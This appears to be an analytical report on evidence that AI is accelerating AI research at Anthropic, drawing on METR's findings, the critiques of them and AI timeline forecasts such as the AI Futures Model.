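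In the adoption surveys, about 32% of employees work for firms that use AI. If half of them used it for tasks that now take a tenth of their working time, and did those tasks twice as fast, this would save about 0.8% of the economy's working hours. Some of this gain might not appear in the statistics at first, because firms spend hours on training staff, connecting systems and reorganising work before they benefit.

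National productivity is also a poor test of whether AI speeds up AI research. A few companies employ most of the researchers involved, who could work several times faster without visibly affecting US output per hour.

Productivity statistics could become a much better test of AI's economic impact in 2027. If the two companies' combined revenue grew fivefold by the third quarter, and each dollar of it still saved two dollars' worth of labour in the United States, the total gain would rise from 0.7% to about 3.4%. That would more than double the 2.1% annual growth in productivity. If revenue grew that much and productivity growth stayed near 2%, the most likely explanations would be that customers were saving much less than two dollars for each dollar they spent, that much of the benefit was going abroad, or that firms were still paying the costs of reorganising.

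## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first in how quickly a few companies improve their models. Those companies keep most of the relevant data secret. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to some of its records. METR's findings are the best outside evidence so far that AI has begun to meaningfully speed up AI research, but they also started a dispute about how much of the change in pace AI caused.

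### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

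On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3× or 3×. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

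Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It says that much of this material can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain about how to put it together. The redactions include METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to take it as an expert's guess.

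At least some of what METR found appears to have surprised it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Greenblatt, who follows the question closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026.

### The acceleration on Anthropic's index

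The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees gained access. This puts public and internal models on one timeline and shows roughly when each model could start helping with research.

METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

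The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices give central estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4×.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' inflated scores would hide part of a real acceleration. A third possibility is that the lower figure reflects the comparison period, which starts in March 2024 and so, for the industry as a whole, includes most of the fast progress that began with reasoning models later that year. A higher starting rate makes the measured acceleration smaller.

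Lorica points out that the AECI also provides little information about work without clear answers. Models' test scores could start improving twice as fast while their ability to choose a good research direction improved no faster than before.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

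The rise is striking, but 26% does not by itself imply a large speedup. Suppose the work that Claude led took no human time at all, and people did the other 74% no faster than before. They could then complete 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. A tenfold increase would require them to do their own 74% about 7.4 times as fast, mostly by using AI as an assistant. The measure counts AI help only where the raters judged that Claude was leading.

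The share is also hard to extrapolate. It grew at least 26-fold in six months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August would reach 50% by February 2027. Neither date is reliable, because the easiest work to hand over probably went first and AI raters may judge their own models' contributions generously. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators enough access to check measures like this one.

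### The August risk report

Anthropic had described a smaller acceleration in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were saturating.

The private version was closer to METR's later estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

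The distinction matters because a factor of 2 is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from more capable models. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold under two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automation rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

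In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the claim and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" it.

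METR had criticized the February edition more harshly, partly because of its staff survey. METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, a possibility that had become the central issue by August.

### Why a doubled pace needs much faster researchers

Cotra argues that a twofold speedup is compatible with the 12× that some Anthropic staff informally report, because researchers' labour is only one of several things that determine progress.

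The first step is to separate algorithmic progress from growth in training compute. Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, which is three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two units at the start and training compute one, the total would have to rise from three to six and algorithms from two to five, which is 2.5 times as fast.

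Cotra therefore starts from 2.5–3×, then widens the range to 2–3× because the overall speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Epoch AI's figures for the industry are 5× annual growth in training compute and 3× from algorithms. At those rates, algorithmic progress would have to speed up about 3.5× to double the overall pace. The more a company depends on bigger training runs, the larger that speedup has to be.

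The next step concerns how researchers find better algorithms. They need ideas and code, but also computing power to test them. Cotra combines the two with the same kind of formula as Kwa's simplest model, known as a Cobb-Douglas function, and gives them equal weight:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute follows its old trend, the whole speedup has to come from labour, which here means researcher uplift, as in Kwa's model. A twofold speedup takes four times the labour and a threefold speedup takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of 4–9×. Greenblatt's April 2026 article for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, calls the same quantity "serial labor acceleration".

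The weights matter a great deal. At other values of the exponent on labour, the required uplift would be:

| Weight of labour | Algorithms 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.75 | 2.5× | 3.4× | 4.3× |
| 0.9 | 2.2× | 2.8× | 3.4× |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers make the easier discoveries first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Anthropic's yearly additions of staff and computing power used to compensate for this, but they are only large enough to maintain the old pace. AI uplift has to keep growing to maintain a faster one.

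For example, suppose research staff double each year, the upper end of a guess by dprkay, and experiment compute quadruples, as Anthropic's total compute spending does. With equal weights, the combined input grows √(2 × 4), or about 2.8-fold, a year. If that growth only sustained the old pace of algorithmic progress, twice that pace would require the input to grow 2.8², or eightfold, a year. Labour would then have to grow 16-fold, since √(16 × 4) = 8. Hiring doubles labour, so AI would have to multiply it by a further eight each year. At that rate, an AI uplift to labour that began at 4× would have to pass 10× after a little more than five months.

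Cotra's own estimate for today is also about 10×, though Cotra thinks much higher or lower values are plausible. This is close to the staff's 12×, which is reassuring but not strong confirmation. Reasonable inputs to the derivation could have produced anything from about 3× to well over 10×, and METR's first trial showed that self-reports like the staff's can be far too high.

The last step also makes the doubled pace look hard to sustain. In the example, the uplift would have to reach 32× after a year to keep algorithms improving twice as fast as before. Better models might provide this, and Cotra thinks the effect could compound rapidly. But if uplift stopped growing at 10×, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate.

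METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the individual bottlenecks. One possible limit is the cost of running so many agents. dprkay cites OpenAI data showing that a 90th-percentile researcher's token spending doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. dprkay thinks that even if the true cost is a tenth of that, only a few more doublings are affordable unless researchers learn to use fewer tokens.

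### A reasoning-model speedup that came late

Some critics accept that Anthropic has sped up but doubt that AI is the cause. One of them, the forum writer nostalgebraist, breaks down the public ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best models on that index began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models continued at their old pace until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast.

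OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their models' rate of improvement only once, about a year apart. If coding agents had added a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as in early 2024. Anthropic's models were already improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either doubling, which would explain why Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents were not yet good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, namely large-scale reinforcement learning.

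This is a serious alternative, and METR's findings are consistent with it. METR thinks non-AI factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which is when nostalgebraist places the break. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes, identified only as L, favours a non-AI explanation, but Anthropic redacted the explanation. Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rule out this account, since a company can move computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning without increasing the total.

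Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break. This means nostalgebraist's argument works only if there was a long delay between the company's first use of the method and its use on a scale large enough to change the trend. Such a delay is plausible, because developers need time to build practice tasks and learn how to train on them.

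OpenAI's recent models provide a better test. If reinforcement learning caused a single doubling at each company, OpenAI should not have accelerated again. GPT-5 scored 150 on the public index in August 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174 some 15 months later. OpenAI therefore gained roughly 19 points a year, compared with 14 for the leading models since September 2024. The comparison uses only two models, and the second had just come out when Epoch AI scored it, but it suggests that OpenAI has accelerated somewhat further. Mowshowitz also considers METR's result consistent with what OpenAI has been saying.

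The late-arrival account and METR's can both be partly right. Reinforcement learning could have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it going as that effect faded. METR's 80% figure refers to the current pace, so a different cause a year earlier would not contradict it.

### More computing power for experiments

An objection from the economist's side accepts that AI has made researchers more productive, but gives much of the credit for faster progress to the chips they use. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

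software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies researchers' productivity by *K*. They can now produce *K* times as many ideas and programs, but without more computing power many of these have to wait for a test. A company that spends its money well would therefore increase R&D compute by the same factor. Progress then speeds up by

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*.

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the speedup and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. AI's direct contribution is then 44% of the whole acceleration (0.55 × 80%), and extra R&D compute contributes 36%.

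METR's confidence about training compute doesn't address this, because experiments use most of a company's R&D compute and final training runs use only a small part. METR also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next 12 months. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding compute. Some of METR's interviews support the argument. One researcher said that only ideas and compute held them up, no longer code, and another said people could try ten ideas at once.

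The calculation assumes that each additional unit of computing power costs the same, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take capacity from training and customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute, and AI's share of the credit goes up. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of R&D compute for AI's share to reach 80%. The market price of chip time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, but the cost of turning customers away could be much higher.

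Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust. If it increased R&D compute by only *K*^*θ*, where *θ* is the completed fraction of the ideal adjustment, AI's share of the combined effect would be

0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45*θ*).

This equals 80% when *θ* is about 0.31, which would mean that Anthropic had made less than a third of the adjustment after a year of faster progress. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because the company constantly has to make decisions about scarce chips. A weight of 0.9 on labour would also bring the result close to METR's guess. But companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff, so a weight that high is unlikely if they spend in proportion to what each input contributes.

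Tadepalli has no record of what Anthropic did and infers the extra computing power from what a rational company would do, which is the weak point of the argument. R&D compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis from Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The average growth of 4x per year doesn't show a recent surge, though it doesn't rule one out. Anthropic also had to serve far more customers in 2026, which should have made it harder to increase the share of its capacity used for research.

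Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips. An estimate of how much slower research would be without AI could therefore reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's split is needed to judge whether a limit on R&D compute would slow progress, and Tadepalli uses it to argue for regulation of that kind.

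The answer also changes Cotra's estimate. If labour and R&D compute rise by the same factor, an initial labour uplift of 2–3× is enough to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, instead of 4–9×. The 2.5× that Kwa estimated for Anthropic's researchers in spring 2026 is within this range. The staff's reports of 12× would then probably be exaggerated, or much of the additional labour would contribute less to progress than the formula assumes.

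### A jump at Mythos

The shape of the AECI data is also disputed. A chart of only public models could show a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after it. In that case, the model's size alone might explain the jump.

METR's data on unreleased models make this reading much harder to defend. Mowshowitz thinks the jump is a fair interpretation of the public data, but points out that the internal models keep improving too quickly to fit it. Including the most recent internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to METR's 1.9×. Anthropic had published the lower figure with one of its smaller Haiku models.

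A jump can still explain part of the rise. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a steeper line after it, and found that this fitted the data quite well. The line after the jump is 1.63 times as steep as the one before, or 1.69 times if AI assistance takes ten weeks to affect new models. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently.

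The smaller Opus models are hard to explain if Mythos Preview's strength came from better algorithms. Opus 4.7 came out just after Mythos Preview and was much weaker. If Anthropic's methods had improved so much, it must have used considerably less training compute for Opus 4.7. Later Opus models improved at almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. That can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trained the later Opus models partly on Mythos's outputs. This technique, called distillation, lets a smaller model catch up without new discoveries.

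Not all of the internal models are independent observations. Two of them each share a date with a public model, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. With so few separate models, the choice of where to bend the trend line can affect the result as much as the scores do.

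Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, one as the most important factor and the other as one of the top two. But if the number of researchers was already growing at a similar rate before October 2025, hiring would explain continued progress, not an acceleration. METR could use the headcount data to check whether that growth sped up, which outsiders can't do.

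### The data that would decide

Monthly figures for Anthropic's use of computing power since early 2024, divided between experiments, final training runs and customers, would test Tadepalli's argument directly. If R&D compute rose well above its previous trend after October 2025, chips account for a large part of the speedup. If it stayed on trend, AI's direct share must be higher than 44% or some other factor contributed. Anthropic has already proposed publishing measurements of compute allocation, but this test would require past figures as well as current ones.

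A record of how much reinforcement learning went into each model would help test nostalgebraist's argument. A sharp increase at Anthropic in late 2025, similar to the one at OpenAI a year earlier, would support it. A speedup that depends on expanding reinforcement learning should fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, while one caused by AI assistance should continue for as long as better models keep making researchers more productive.

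Scores from more models would show whether the old pace has returned. Over six months, the AECI would gain about 14.5 points at METR's rate and 7.5 at the old one. The public ECI score for Claude Fable 5 had a 90% interval of roughly three points on either side. If AECI scores are about as precise, a few new models could be enough to tell the two rates apart. It would still be hard to tell METR's 1.9× from dprkay's 1.63×, because scores at those rates would differ by only about two points after six months. Epoch AI has compared several possible shapes for capability trends, including a single line, a line with one bend and separate lines for reasoning and other models. Running the same comparison on Anthropic's full internal data would make the result depend less on where one analyst chose to draw the break.

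None of these records would measure how much slower Anthropic's researchers would be without AI. The company could measure this by randomly assigning older models to some research teams for several weeks and comparing how many useful results each team produced with the same computing power. Anthropic would have to accept slower research during the experiment, and staff who now depend on agents might resist, as the developers in METR's second trial did. Even a short trial with last year's models would provide a direct comparison between researchers with different levels of AI help, which the published evidence lacks.

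## Models that turn the trends into dates

METR's findings at Anthropic led some forecasters to move their dates earlier by a year or more. How far such a finding should move a date depends on the model used to turn it into a forecast. The AI Futures Project has documented its models unusually well, including their mistakes and revisions since April 2025.

### Extending the horizon trend

The simplest method extends the growth of METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that would amount to full automation of coding. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, it would have to double 5.6 times to reach a working year, about 2,000 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there in May 2028.

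Nobody knows which horizon would count as full automation. A working month might be enough, since programmers divide most large projects into smaller jobs. But a programmer who has spent years on a project knows things that a newcomer can't pick up in a month. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model published with *AI 2027* together, but Lifland set the threshold at ten years and Jurkovic set it at six weeks.

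The growth could also be superexponential, which means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares steady doubling with growth in which the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time:

| Horizon that counts as full automation | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.1 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
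| One working year | 5.6 | May 2028 | January 2028 |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 100 working years | 12.3 | May 2030 | November 2028 |

Raising the threshold from one year to 100 years delays the date by two years under steady doubling. The delay is only ten months under superexponential growth, because the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. All these dates use 50% horizons.

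AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* makes two arguments for superexponential growth in AI time horizons. First, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. Second, later doublings should be easier because long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. Someone who can run a ten-year project, for example, probably has little to learn before running a twenty-year one.

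The first argument implies that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI is to surpass people at everything, but it doesn't give a date. Past data don't show a steady upward bend. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, the best fit was two separate straight lines. This suggests a switch from one exponential trend to a steeper one, probably because of reasoning models.

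### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. The model forecast when a company would have a Superhuman Coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's trend, giving a 45% weight to superexponential growth. It then moved the date earlier to account for AI's help with research.

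titotal objected that very different curves fit the same data. Two superexponential curves could both match METR's measurements closely, yet one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the modellers' assumptions. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted earlier horizons poorly and implied implausible speedups of past research. On this basis, titotal argued that people should not make life decisions based on the model.

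The backward test exposed a bug in how the code estimated AI's effect on research between the present and the arrival of the Superhuman Coder. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast nine months later. After further corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

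The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500 but rejected most of titotal's other objections. It now thinks superexponential growth deserved a probability above 45%, and it argues that combining a flawed model with intuition is better than using intuition alone.

Correcting the model's code moved its forecast date by 27 months, so titotal was right about the model's precision, and the date is a poor basis for detailed plans. But because the forecasters published their model, critics could find the errors and calculate their effect, which is impossible with a forecast based on intuition.

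### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new version, which centres on effective compute and simulates the research loop.

The model divides the future into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can get as much coding done alone as a present-day company's human programmers would without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power. In the model's original version, forecasters guessed which time horizon this corresponds to, then extended METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute it would take.

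In the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when it automates coding, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research.

The third stage follows AI as it improves itself without human researchers. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas become harder to find. With the median settings of December 2025 and only taste improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster instead, a pattern people call an intelligence explosion.

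Each simulation uses different values for the uncertain quantities. Some values come from data, but many are guesses. The forecasters also adjust the final result by judgement. In December, for example, Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the Superhuman Coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one. The delay had four sources:

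| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI has less effect on research before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly time horizons | 1 year |

In the old model, a constant twofold boost from AI made software improve twice as fast forever. The new model accounts for discoveries becoming harder to make. Lifland attributes only 0.6 years of the delay to 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected.

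### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, because they are less uncertain about how much uplift would amount to full automation than about what time horizon would.

A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution. The waiting time is then

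months = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20×. The ratio in the formula is 19 ÷ 1, and log₂ 19 is about 4.25. At five months each, 4.25 doublings take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Other inputs give these dates:

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Threshold | Automated Coder |
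|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | November 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | May 2028 |
| 2× | 8 months | 20× | June 2029 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | September 2028 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 20× | May 2029 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | September 2027 |

The 32× threshold is the full model's median. It delays the date by only four months, whereas using a doubling time of 8 months instead of 3.5 changes the date by 19 months.

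The doubling time affects the date more than any other input, but it rests on only two surveys of Anthropic's staff and the impressions of a few researchers. The surveys imply that it is about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who suspected that uplift was growing more slowly.

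The revenue method assumes that a leading AI company's annualised revenue grows exponentially with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold with each 15-point rise. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so they used a current rate of 5× to 7× a year, and then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder.

Suppose the threshold were revenue of $1 trillion a year. Anthropic, which was at $81 billion at the end of October 2026, would reach it in March 2028 if its revenue grew 6× a year, but not until September 2029 if it grew at the August to October pace of about 2.4× a year. One slow quarter can therefore change the date by a year and a half, even though revenue is easier to measure than uplift.

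All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he saw as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

In the full model, uplift grows faster as AI automates more of the work, so its dates can be earlier than those of the simple formula. After their own adjustments, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

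| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agreed about how soon it could happen. Their 10% dates are five months apart, while their 90% dates are 40 years apart.

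### How the dates moved

The forecasters' medians moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. In this table AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | about 2030 | 2032 |
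| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast had been 2027 since late 2022 and moved to 2028 in February 2025. It attributes the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about how much AI would still have to learn after mastering a benchmark of research tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the scenario kept its original date anyway, partly because changing it would have been annoying, and suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

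Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the timelines model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers down. Early results from the AI Futures Model led him to move it to 2035 in November. Several newspapers exaggerated the shift by comparing the new medians with the scenario's date of 2027, which was not a median forecast in April 2025.

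New measurements caused the reversal in April 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's updated task set and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. The April revision therefore rested partly on his judgement of one model, as well as on better data.

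In August the new uplift and revenue methods moved Kokotajlo's median about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. METR's report was the main cause of the November revision, which came less than three months later.

### From METR's estimates to a date in 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. The figure follows from METR's estimates that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused 80% of the increase. AI's share of the 0.9 increase is then 0.72, which makes the pace 1.72 times the old one. Dividing the credit on a logarithmic scale instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7.

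Both inputs are uncertain. METR's range runs from 1.3× to 3×, so with 80% of the credit, AI's factor would be between 1.24× and 2.6×. If AI's direct share were only 44%, as Tadepalli argues, the factor would be 1.4×.

Other estimates of the researcher uplift needed to double the pace of progress fall on both sides of Cotra's 4–9×. Kwa guessed about 3.5× in July, while Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40×. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's estimate and expects that 40× would much more than double the pace. METR's later finding of a doubled pace is easier to reconcile with Kwa's figure than with Anthropic's, since even Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of only about 12×.

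In August, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would raise the pace to 1.7× or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

In November Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate a new date for that milestone:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
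| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7× | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The straight-line method extends the recent pace and gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the settings. This result is more persuasive than the February date because it does not assume that AI will speed up progress further.

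The February date comes from keeping only the simulations that have a 1.7× pace in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 meet that condition. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because its structure is wrong, the remaining simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a pace of only 1.2× in May 2026, the forecast date moved later.

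All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Most of their methods point to 2027, but the methods are not independent, because nearly all use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it.

### What other forecasters expect

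Several other researchers also moved their dates earlier after METR's report. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants development paused. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

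Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He also worries that some people are overreacting, because the AI companies had been describing a similar pace for months before METR confirmed it.

A panel polled in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

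Some sceptics of the early dates accept the benchmark trends but doubt that they are a good guide to real work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. Two forecasters can therefore predict the same test scores and still disagree by years about when work will be automated. Naam found that horizons on OpenAI's own work grew more slowly than METR's trend, which supports the sceptics, though the finding covers only a few months.

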